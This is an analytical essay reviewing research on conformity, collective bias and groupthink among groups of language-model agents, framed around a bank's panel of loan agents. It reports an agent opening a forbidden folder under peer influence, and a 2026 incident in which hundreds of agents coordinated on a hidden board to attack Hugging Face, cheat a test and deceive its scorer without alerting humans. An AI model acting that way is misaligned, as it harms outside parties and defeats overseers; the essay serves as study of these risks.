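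Group bias in software is older than language models. Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated simple programs that had learned nothing from human text but could help one another and copy one another's strategies. Under indirect reciprocity, a program that helps another is likely to receive help from others, who take its reputation into account. Each program had some level of prejudice against outsiders, and programs with a common prejudice formed a group. Over time, prejudice and cooperation evolved together, with programs directing their help to their own group.

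The simulation shows that prejudice can spread among programs without any human example to imitate, so a group of programs that discriminates hasn't necessarily learned to do so from human data. It doesn't show that prejudice appears from nothing, since the researchers made it one of the traits a program could have. The programs also didn't resemble an agent that reads a loan file.

### A social network of agents

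Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every account is an agent. People write a short description, called a backstory, for most agents, and the agents then post, reply and follow one another without supervision. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed about 7 million posts by 32,000 agents, collected between April 2023 and May 2024.

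The agents' posts drifted away from their backstories over time. Agents also became more similar to those they followed, by about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so the backstories alone can't explain it. Imitation could explain it, but so could a topic becoming popular with everyone at once. Hashemi and Macy describe their study as descriptive, not causal.

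Some of their measurements resemble a group bias. Of 1,988 agents with a clear political lean, 1,678 leaned liberal. One measure of polarisation was 0.78, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks. But the agents scored only 0.13 on a measure of how far they connect with politically similar agents, compared with 0.58 for people. More importantly, nobody measured the same agents' politics in isolation, so there is no way to tell whether interaction added to the liberal lean or the agents had it from the start.

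A second study separates imitation from the tendency to connect with similar accounts. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had GPT-4o mini rate each agent's weekly posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine language) to 100 (stereotypically feminine) for *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*. Agents tended to follow others with similar scores. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5%, though for part of the year agents were slightly more likely to follow those with different scores. Clear signs that agents' scores moved towards those of the accounts they followed appeared only in weeks 33 to 48.

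Agents sorted themselves by style during the year, but the average score of the whole population didn't drift in either direction. The platform changed its underlying models during the study, which could have affected both patterns. Chirper.ai therefore offers field evidence that agents influence one another over long periods, but not that this influence produces collective bias as the laboratory studies define it.

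### How much of collective bias is inherited?

Individual agents probably get their leans largely from human data. In the opinion experiments, most pairs of models leaned in similar directions across topics, and the similarity was strongest among models from the same developer. De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training text and similar goals in post-training. When a group only amplifies such a lean, much of the resulting bias is inherited, though its size depends on the number of agents.

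Inheritance from human data is a weaker explanation when interaction creates or reverses a bias. It is hard to think of a human prejudice that would make an agent follow its partner to M after two failures but not to Q. The models also disagreed about "her" and "his" in groups, although they had presumably learned from much of the same text. An accident of training could explain both results. Post-training isn't necessary for the effect, since Ashery and colleagues also found it in models without post-training. Flint and colleagues suspect a mixture of training text, post-training and the wording of the prompt, but say their experiment can't separate them.

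Why models tend to follow a majority is also uncertain. They may be imitating the conformity that is common in human writing, but a program that predicts text may also continue a repeated answer just because it is repeated. The close fit to the equation doesn't favour either explanation, since the same equation describes magnets, which don't learn.

A direct test would train otherwise identical models on texts with different biases and compare how groups of each behave. None of these studies did that. A comparison with humans would also help. People develop conventions in the naming game too, but Ashery and colleagues say collective bias appears to be specific to language models, pending tests in people.

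The experiments leave out much of what a bank's agents would do. Nearly all the results on bias come from a choice between two options, and every group consisted of copies of one model. In a group of different models, opposite biases on "her" and "his" might cancel out, or the bias of the model whose agents switch less readily might prevail. The agents also had no task. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo described the first majority-following experiment as having no memory, no stakes and no correct answer. An agent with a loan file has evidence that could lead it to depart from a convention or a majority. Agents that debate can share such evidence, although debates can also end in a biased consensus.

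A bank can test for a collective bias without knowing where it came from. It could ask its agents to label several hundred invented firms that fit "seasonal" and "unstable" equally well, first one agent at a time and then in groups of the size it plans to use. If single agents split evenly and the groups nearly always chose "unstable", the bank would have found a collective bias. It should then repeat the test with meaningless letters as labels, to see whether the bias depends on the words or on how the agents interact.

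## Groupthink as Janis defined it, and whether agents show it

Groupthink requires a wish for agreement that displaces critical appraisal. It is narrower than herding or collective bias, which can lead a group to a wrong answer even if no member holds back a doubt. Janis set out the theory in 1971 and 1972 to explain how able, well-informed advisers came to approve disastrous plans. In his account, certain conditions lead a group to seek agreement for its own sake, which produces up to eight symptoms. A group with most of these symptoms tends to decide badly.

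### Janis's theory and the Bay of Pigs

Janis described three kinds of prior condition:

- The group is cohesive, meaning that its members get on well and value belonging to it. Janis considered this the most important condition, always present in groupthink but not enough to cause it.
- The group has structural faults. It may have little contact with outsiders, a leader who announces a preference early, no set procedure for weighing options, or members with similar backgrounds and views.
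- The situation is stressful because of an outside threat, recent failures, or a very difficult or morally troubling decision.

His main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. President Kennedy's team inherited the plan from the previous administration and accepted the CIA's assumptions, including that Fidel Castro's army and air force were weak. The team ignored Senator J. William Fulbright's objections. The adviser Arthur Schlesinger also had doubts but played them down.

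The table lists Janis's eight symptoms, with a possible counterpart for each in the bank's panel of loan agents.

| Symptom | In a group of people | In a panel of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members are too optimistic and take large risks | Agents give the loan a lower risk of default together than alone |
| Belief in the group's morality | Members stop asking whether the plan is right | Agents raise fewer concerns about rules or fairness in a group |
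| Rationalisation | Members explain warnings away | Agents mention the letter about the hotel only to dismiss it |
| Stereotyping of opponents | Members dismiss critics as weak, biased or stupid | Agents discount a warning because it comes from outside the panel |
| Self-censorship | Members keep their doubts to themselves | An agent refuses the loan in private and approves it in public |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members take silence for agreement | An agent overestimates how many others would approve in private |
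| Pressure on dissenters | Members treat an objection as disloyalty | Agents urge an objector to give way without offering new evidence |
| Mindguards | Someone shields the group from unwelcome information | An agent leaves the letter out of its summary for the others |

A group affected by groupthink typically considers few alternatives and doesn't fully examine its aims or the risks of its choice. It searches poorly for information, notices mainly what supports its choice, doesn't reconsider options it has rejected and makes no fallback plan.

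Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs invasion with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which largely the same people handled well. By then Kennedy had changed the procedure. He invited outside experts, divided his advisers into subgroups and stayed away from some meetings so that his own opinion wouldn't sway them.

### How well the theory holds for people

Psychologists have rarely confirmed the full theory. A 1990 review by Park counted only 16 empirical studies, which partly supported the theory. None showed that cohesion, the condition Janis considered essential, had an overall effect on groupthink.

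Two reviews in the same 1998 journal issue drew different conclusions from a similarly thin literature. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found a small but growing body of research and thought the theory still useful as a source of research ideas. Fuller and Aldag (1998), playing devil's advocate in *Organizational Tonypandy*, called the whole experience with groupthink "an unfortunate episode in the history of group problem solving research". Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, reported that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results.

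Some parts of Janis's theory have more support than others. Studies generally support isolation from outsiders and similarity among members as predictors of groupthink. In a 1989 study, McCauley found that these two conditions and a leader who promotes a preferred option predicted groupthink, while cohesion didn't.

The historical cases are also weaker evidence than they look. Janis built the theory on six of them, four fiascos and two successes, according to an EBSCO research summary. He knew how each had ended when he looked for symptoms of groupthink, so he could easily have read ordinary agreement as a warning sign. Roderick Kramer re-examined two of the fiascos in 1998 with newer evidence and concluded that Kennedy had sought more outside advice than Janis thought, and had relied more on his own judgment than on the group's.

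A defender of the theory can reply that laboratory groups are a poor test, because strangers who meet for an hour have no friendship to protect and little at stake. Aldag notes in The Psychologist that Janis apparently found experiments sterile. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the theory with case studies that can't isolate causes and experiments that may not produce groupthink.

Aldag also recalls that he and Fuller found at least four meanings of "groupthink" in use. A strict meaning requires a group to show every symptom, while a loose one covers almost any bad consensus. Requiring agents to show the complete pattern would be unfair, since researchers have seldom confirmed it in people, but counting every unanimous error as groupthink would also be wrong. Aldag and Fuller proposed instead to measure the parts, such as the number of options a group considers, without assuming that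 any of them is a fault. This suits agents well, since software can record every option they mention.

### Which of the conditions agents meet

*GILCID* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure groupthink in agents. It draws on Janis's theory and on experiments with human groups, and uses five measures for groupthink and three related phenomena: polarisation, the silence of minorities and pressure to conform. The study reports "human-like groupthink dynamics" in its groups of agents, whose decisions and expressed positions shifted systematically. Task type, group size and authority within the group affected these shifts. The study also proposes two countermeasures that need no retraining.

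The three related phenomena overlap only partly with Janis's theory. Pressure to conform resembles the pressure on dissenters that he described. But polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, can happen without anyone suppressing doubts. For example, if four agents have each found a different sound reason to approve a loan, they should all be more confident after sharing them. Minorities can also fall silent in a large public whose members have no bond with one another. Such results support parts of the theory, but to attribute them to groupthink as Janis defined it, researchers would also have to show that cohesion or a preference for agreement caused them.

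Cohesion is the hardest condition to reproduce. Two copies of a model have no friendship to protect, and they have no shared past unless someone saves a record. The nearest substitute is a label that puts agents in the same group. *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the study with the coloured groups, also tested groups based on real differences. Models adopted a wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the majority had no label and 17.4% when it consisted of AI assistants like themselves. With a human majority the rate was 11.8%, not clearly different from the rate with no label. It fell to 6.9% when the majority came from a different model family, which also resembles the stereotyping of outsiders. A label therefore has some of the effect on models that cohesion would, but much less than it had on people in the human version of the experiment.

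Most agent groups meet two of Janis's structural conditions by design, because their members are similar and insulated from outside information. Five copies of one model are more alike than the members of any cabinet, and they get outside information only through their prompts or tools. These two conditions also have the best support in research on people. But copies of one model share errors even when they don't communicate, so their similarity alone may explain a unanimous verdict.

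Directive leadership is easy to set up, since the bank can have a "chief underwriter" agent speak first. Agents have no known equivalent of the feeling of stress. The bank can mention a deadline or earlier failures in the prompt, or assign an impossible task, but any effect would show only that the model responds to such circumstances.

A group's decisions are easier to examine than its feelings. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, adapted a psychology test that gives some members important facts the others lack, so that the group has to pool its information. A group that doesn't pool it has one of the defects in decision-making that Janis described. But it may not have groupthink, because an agent can leave out a fact when it misjudges what matters as well as when it is reluctant to disagree.

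### Private doubts and public answers

Self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity have the most developed tests. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 workplace cases in which four agents had to decide whether to go ahead with an action, block it or send it for review. In one, a bank's compliance officer examines a $5 million transfer that passes through several new, anonymous digital wallets. The client's documents are complete but its explanation is vague, so the right answer is to send the transfer for review.

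Each agent first decided alone. It then decided again after reading comments that hinted at a particular wrong answer but reported no votes, and it guessed what the other agents privately thought. In one control version the comments were neutral, and in another they openly recommended a decision. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Right alone | Right after neutral comments | Right after hints | Right after open recommendations | Wrong about the others' private view |
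|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 75% | 61% | 66% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 75% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 81% | 58% | 63% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 60% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 73% | 29% | 26% | 56% |

All nine models lost accuracy after the hints, by 13 to 48 percentage points. In 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, at least three agents were right alone but at most one was right in public. Neutral comments did little harm to most models, so the hints themselves were responsible. But neutral comments lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy slightly more than the hints did, so any added text may have been enough to distract it.

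The gap between private and public answers may reflect a change of mind rather than self-censorship, because the agents gave their private answers before reading the comments. A study could test this by having two copies of an agent read the comments, then comparing their answers when only one copy expects an audience. The study in which YS gave agents a secret opinion comes closer to Janis's symptom because those agents had a view to hide, although the prompt had assigned them that view.

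The evidence for an illusion of unanimity has a similar weakness. The researchers scripted the comments themselves, but scored each agent's guesses about the other agents against those agents' private decisions. An agent that took the comments as a sign of what the others believed was using the only evidence it had. The wrong guesses also don't seem to explain the wrong decisions. Of these five models, Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged the other agents most often but lost only 16 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5 7B misjudged them least often and lost 48. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their totals whether false beliefs about the group changed the agents' decisions.

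In the last version, the agents saw what the others had decided alone, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B returned to 77%. The agents more likely copied the majority than corrected a false impression of the others' views. Agents running the same model often agree when alone, so one that merely adopted the majority of those private decisions would also be right about 77% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B also followed open recommendations to the wrong answer more often than any other model.

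Reid and colleagues suggest measures that don't depend on a final vote. An experimenter can count how often an agent criticises a proposal when alone and in a group, and check whether it holds colleagues' work to the same standards as outsiders'. A drop in criticism would show that the group was examining proposals less, even if its verdict was right. The researchers caution that such habits may change once agents have real stakes and incomplete information.

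### The spiral of silence

In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation. The majority then looks larger than it is, and more of the minority falls silent. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, looked for this pattern by having 100 agents rate the same film in turn, from 1 to 10. They used GPT-4o mini and several small open models, with films too recent to be in the training data. Some agents saw the average of the earlier ratings, and some received a personal profile with an occupation and interests. Combining the two gave four conditions:

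| What each agent received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Average rating and profile | Opinions differed at first, then one side grew and the ratings converged |
| Average rating only | The early opinion, good or bad, barely changed, and the ratings were nearly identical |
| Profile only | Ratings stayed varied, with no lasting majority |
| Neither | Ratings were almost uniformly positive from the start |

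The comparison between the first and third conditions is the most informative because it tests whether majorities grew only because most of the profiles happened to suit a film. Agents with profiles alone showed no such trend, so the average rating must have contributed. The second condition is weaker evidence of conformity, even though its agents appeared to conform more, because without profiles they differed very little to begin with.

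Each agent had to give a rating, so none could fall silent. The experiment therefore shows opinions converging, but not those with unpopular opinions withdrawing. An experiment on silence would let agents decline to rate and measure whether those in the minority did so more often. The prompt also presented the earlier ratings as the "Movie average rating", which looks like the score on a film website and is reasonable evidence of quality. An agent that moved towards it might have been using it to judge the film, without regard for its own standing among the other raters.

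The researchers also found that agents stayed closer to the average rating when their profile resembled the film's plot summary, and suggest that these agents were more confident. But confidence would be an odd reason to follow others. A simpler possibility is that people who like a kind of film tend to rate it similarly, in which case the agents would have given similar ratings without seeing the average.

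### Pressure on a colleague

Open pressure may work less well on agents than a silent example. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Check Point in which an agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. The correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with scripted messages from ten teammates.

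In one series of runs, the agent opened the folder 33% of the time when teammates applied no pressure. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, to 9% when they argued that obeying it was too costly, and to 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour. In a second series, teammates first promised to obey the rule and later said they had changed their minds, without giving reasons or asking the agent to join them. The violation rate rose from 44% when no teammate changed their mind to 98% when eight did.

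Direct pressure, one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, therefore backfired on this agent. Its replies to the arguments described the rule as "categorical", so urging it to break the rule may have drawn its attention to the rule. Teammates who changed sides made the agent more likely to break the rule. Their reports may have made it conform, or may have suggested that the company tolerated violations. The results come from one model and one scenario, which had been adjusted so that the agent started out roughly undecided.

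In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason. Models therefore don't reliably report group pressure, as the BenchForm experiments also suggested, so its absence from an agent's recorded reasoning doesn't rule it out.

### Can a program without a wish for harmony show groupthink?

One could argue, without any experiment, that language models can't show groupthink, however much their behaviour resembles it, because groupthink requires a wish for harmony and they have no such wish.

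The first premise is true by definition, since Janis wrote of "strivings for unanimity" that override realistic appraisal. The weak evidence on cohesion doesn't refute it, because strangers can also want to avoid an argument. But the psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms are common in groups without Janis's conditions. He proposed other conditions, including identification with a group and low confidence in one's own ability. If he is right, the symptoms matter in more groups than Janis's theory covers. Janis couldn't observe a wish for unanimity directly, so he inferred it from accounts of what people had said and done. The same kind of evidence is available for agents.

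Whether the second premise holds depends on what "wish" means. If a wish is a felt desire, there is no good evidence that models wish for harmony. If it is a tendency to choose agreement over accuracy, many models have it towards users, in the form of sycophancy. The evidence that they have it towards other agents is more mixed. Most models in the fruit vote conformed more when the ballot was public, which is the behaviour normative influence would produce. But training models to follow instructions made them less likely to adopt a majority's wrong answer, which is not what we would expect if they had a general tendency to please.

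So the argument works only if groupthink requires a felt desire. The functional reply is that it requires a state that does the same work, whatever it feels like. Zhong and colleagues reply in this spirit that their film raters produced a spiral of silence "without any emotional drive". That is too quick for groupthink, because agents can converge for many reasons. A stricter version would require two things:

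1. The agent changes its answer when agreement becomes more valuable and the evidence stays the same.
2. The agent also drops checks or objections that it would have made alone.

The fruit vote met the first requirement, but choosing between an apple and a banana involves nothing to check. The bank could test both requirements by adding a sentence to the agents' prompts that praises panels for reaching unanimous decisions, then comparing their reviews with those of agents that hadn't read it. If the agents given the sentence approved the bakery's loan more often and mentioned the hotel's contract less often, they would have shown everything Janis described except the feeling.

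The second requirement addresses the objection that this makes groupthink too common. It rules out magnets, for example, which line up with their neighbours but have no critical judgement to lose. A more serious objection is that the same behaviour can have different causes and need different remedies. Kennedy's absence from meetings helped because his advisers felt freer to speak. Removing the chief underwriter's opinion from the other agents' prompts could also help, but only by changing the text they respond to. A secret ballot would help only if the model's answers depend on who will see them. So the bank can't tell which of Janis's remedies will work just by calling the behaviour groupthink.

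### The Hugging Face incident

The hardest case arose outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

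Gizmodo compared the agents to people swept up in a mob, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites the incident as an example of shared identity and strong pressure to follow group norms. Much of the report fits that description. The agents called one another "peers" and the group "the collective", and often helped others without benefiting their own task. One agent acted as a leader, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Another noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but rationalised continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

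Agents also used direct pressure. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might produce information for the others. One of them promised to take part, reasoning that "we should obey collective", but then tried to delay. A second agent told it that its own chances were already ruined and that the result would "save hundreds", and asked it to honour its commitment. The first agent apparently went through with the experiment, citing fairness among its reasons.

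More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, and the investigators found only one that refused outright. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. In one case that closely matches the illusion of unanimity, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent.

Other behaviour fits Janis's theory badly. The groups Janis described stop asking whether a plan is right, but many of these agents recognised that the attack was wrong and went ahead anyway. The group sometimes invited dissent and acted on it. When one agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. Agents also criticised weak ideas. When some blamed a series of unexplained system restarts on memory errors, others posted counterexamples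 and the theory lost support.

Most agents also had a reason of their own to join. The investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their test and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or returning favours. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels closely, and the agent in the Check Point experiment shows that peers can influence an agent without being mentioned. Still, an agent that joins an attack because it expects to gain isn't giving up its judgement for the sake of harmony.

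The 90% figure is also a poor measure of group pressure, because the agents on the board weren't a random sample. Many had found it while looking for a way to cheat on a task they couldn't solve, so they were already willing to break rules. About 95% of those involved ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and copies of one model may misbehave alike without persuading one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility. An OpenAI researcher also said that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments readily. The investigation had no comparison group of similar agents that saw the same opportunity but no messages from peers.

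The group's most damaging mistake was a false belief about scoring. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they thought the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have simply submitted the answers. Pursuing a damaging plan on a false assumption recalls the Bay of Pigs, but these agents didn't protect the assumption from scrutiny, and several risked their own results to find out how the scoring worked. The belief came from a research paper describing the test, which many of them had read, and newcomers then picked it up from the message board. A shared source and repetition are enough to explain the mistake, even if the agents had no wish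 to agree with each other.

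## When discussion corrects errors, when it spreads them, and what helps

Discussion can remove an error or spread it, and it did both among the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Developers often make agents discuss a question on purpose, hoping that they will correct one another. The usual procedure, called multi-agent debate, has four steps:

1. Each agent answers alone and gives its reasons.
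2. Software copies the other agents' answers and reasons into each agent's next prompt, which asks for an updated answer.
3. The exchange repeats, usually for two or three rounds in all.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

This kind of debate is closer to comparing notes, because no agent has to defend a side. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). On six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, their groups of agents did better than a single model, even one that reasoned step by step or reviewed its own answer.

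### Voting explains most of the gain

A group that debates and then votes has two advantages over a single agent: several answers to count, and members who can learn from one another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by comparing a majority vote taken before any discussion with votes taken after each of nine versions of debate. Five copies of one model answered questions from seven sets, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. The table shows average accuracy.

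| Model | One agent | Five agents, vote only | Five agents, best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Qwen's advantage from voting alone came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods tied at about 73%. Llama's vote beat its best debate on six of the seven sets. With a larger Qwen model, voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and debate 94.0%, compared with 75.7% for a single agent. So discussion usually improved on the vote little or not at all, and sometimes made the answers less accurate.

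Longer debates didn't help. When every Qwen agent saw all the others' answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. When one agent merged the others' answers, accuracy was at most 66.7%, lower than a single agent's. A bank that has a chief underwriter summarise the panel's views after each round would be using a similar design.

Choi, Zhu and Li also give a mathematical argument for why discussion might not help. Picture an agent's opinion as an urn with six balls marked "refuse", the right answer, and four marked "approve". The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then adds one ball for each answer it sees, including its own. If five agents start with the same urn, on average three of their five answers will be "refuse", so the expected share of "refuse" balls after one round is

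(6 + 5 × 0.6) / (10 + 5) = 0.6,

the same as before. In any one debate the share may rise or fall, but on average it stays where it began. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Discussion can make the final vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer and their average accuracy is still 60%, the group is right only 60% of the time.

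The urn model leaves out the main purpose of debate, which is to let good arguments persuade. Its agents only count answers, so the proof can't show that debate is useless. But in tests, the agents' accuracy also stayed nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that good arguments had little net effect there. Medical questions were a partial exception. When agents took roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting.

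### Right answers abandoned in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed models of different ability. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and the weaker Mistral 7B, and compared majority votes before and after two rounds of debate. Here are six of the groups:

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
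| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

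Debate lowered accuracy on the common-sense questions in all ten groups, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. It helped most in the last two groups in the table, where a single strong agent could lead weaker ones to the right answer. But GPT-4o mini working alone scored 82.6% on general knowledge and 93.2% on mathematics, so anyone who knew it was the strongest agent would have done better in both groups to skip the debate and use its answer.

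Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can do harm even when strong agents outnumber weak ones. Their evidence for this is thin because groups with two GPT agents and one weaker agent lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The losses in groups of Llama and Mistral agents are much clearer.

Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some of this is expected, because a group that starts out 80% right has four right answers for every wrong one. But agents were also most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong.

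*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* compares how often models abandon right answers with how often they correct wrong ones. Four small models answered each question, read the answers of six invented peers and then answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

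That comparison exaggerates the difference. In the divided group, three peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the group unanimously right added three votes to the right answer, while making it unanimously wrong added at least five to a single wrong answer and removed all three right ones. The questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder. The experiment still shows that unsupported votes can do a lot of damage, even to an agent that has already committed to an answer.

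### Bigger and stronger sides

*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 2,500 debates between agents on topics such as basic income and the death penalty. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o had to choose the more persuasive side. When both sides used the same larger model, the neutral agent chose the supporters in 63.5% of turns if they outnumbered the opponents two to one, and in 39.4% if they were outnumbered.

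The debaters' ability mattered more. In one-against-one debates, supporters won 74.3% of turns when they had the larger model and 39.8% when they had the smaller one. A lone debater with a larger model also beat two with smaller models, winning about 62% of turns, averaged across supporters and opponents.

None of these questions has a right answer, so the neutral agent made no demonstrable mistake by changing sides. It was also following its instructions, which were to pick the more persuasive side, and two debaters can make more arguments than one. To test whether numbers alone matter, researchers would have to give both sides the same arguments and vary only how many agents presented them.

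The same influences can mislead an agent when a question has a right answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads its peers' views and decides for the group. The agent's accuracy fell as more peers argued for a wrong answer, as those peers became more capable, and as their arguments grew longer. A bank should therefore be wary of letting one agent write a long, fluent case for a loan when the others write only a line or two.

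### How a small lean becomes a consensus

Debate can also amplify a bias that the agents share. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had groups of agents choose stock portfolios and judge which of two AI-written replies was better. The agents tended to favour American shares and replies from their own model. At low temperatures, which make a model's output less random, the bias in their first answers became a consensus within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the bias affected the groups less.

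Okawa explains this with much the same equation that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to agents following a majority. Again, m runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. On average, its value in the next round is

tanh[(λ × n × m + h) / T],

where λ is the strength of conformity, n the number of other agents each agent sees, h the agents' own bias and T the temperature. The tipping point comes when λ × n / T is about 1. Suppose λ × n = 1 and h = 0.05. At T = 0.5, the agents' separate answers split 55:45, and three rounds of discussion turn this into 65:35, 80:20 and then 93:7. At T = 1.5, the split starts at 52:48 and never gets much beyond 55:45. In small groups the change from one pattern to the other is gradual, because luck plays a larger part.

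The equation suggests that a biased consensus could be prevented by raising the temperature, showing each agent fewer of the others' answers, or using agents that respond differently. Okawa tested the last option with groups of three agents choosing between two symbols or names, where any consensus counted as bias. Depending on how much bias the experiment added, groups of identical agents ended between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing models reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, with the most uneven split going from 85:15 to 75:25.

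Groups of agents with mixed temperatures also showed less bias and did better on the portfolio and judging tasks. The judging result is more convincing because Okawa scored it against human verdicts, whereas a portfolio's return depends heavily on the period. More randomness is a particular problem in lending, since two applicants with identical files may get different decisions.

### Remedies, and what they cost

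Any remedy that makes agents harder to mislead may also make them harder to correct. A drop in conformity is therefore not enough to show that a remedy helps overall, and many studies report less fully on whether agents still accept valid corrections.

The best-supported remedy is to take a vote before the agents have any contact, since voting alone matched or beat most debates. The bank has to count those first verdicts as votes, because the models in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* abandoned their first answers even though they could still see them. Choi, Zhu and Li tried a compromise in which an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen's two-round debates to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. Because the rule protected only agents in the majority, it wouldn't have helped a lone agent with the right answer.

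Agents that vote without discussion can't learn from one another. This matters little when they have all read the same file, but it matters a lot when one agent has a document that the others lack.

Using different models reduces a shared bias, as in Okawa's mixed groups, but models from different developers still share many errors. Adding a weak model for variety can also make results worse. A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent did worse than three Llama agents on every test, even before they debated.

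Asking agents to reason before they answer is easy and often effective. Among the 12 models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, reasoning cut conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. The study also cites evidence that reasoning makes models less willing to accept a correct consensus. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong, and asking models to reflect made them less willing to change their answers at all.

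In their BenchForm experiments, Weng and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on large Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. They measured independence, the share of a model's right answers that it kept both when a previously reliable group was wrong and when a previously unreliable group was right. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with a description of an independent thinker raised independence from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2. But this change also made both models less likely to adopt a right answer from the group.

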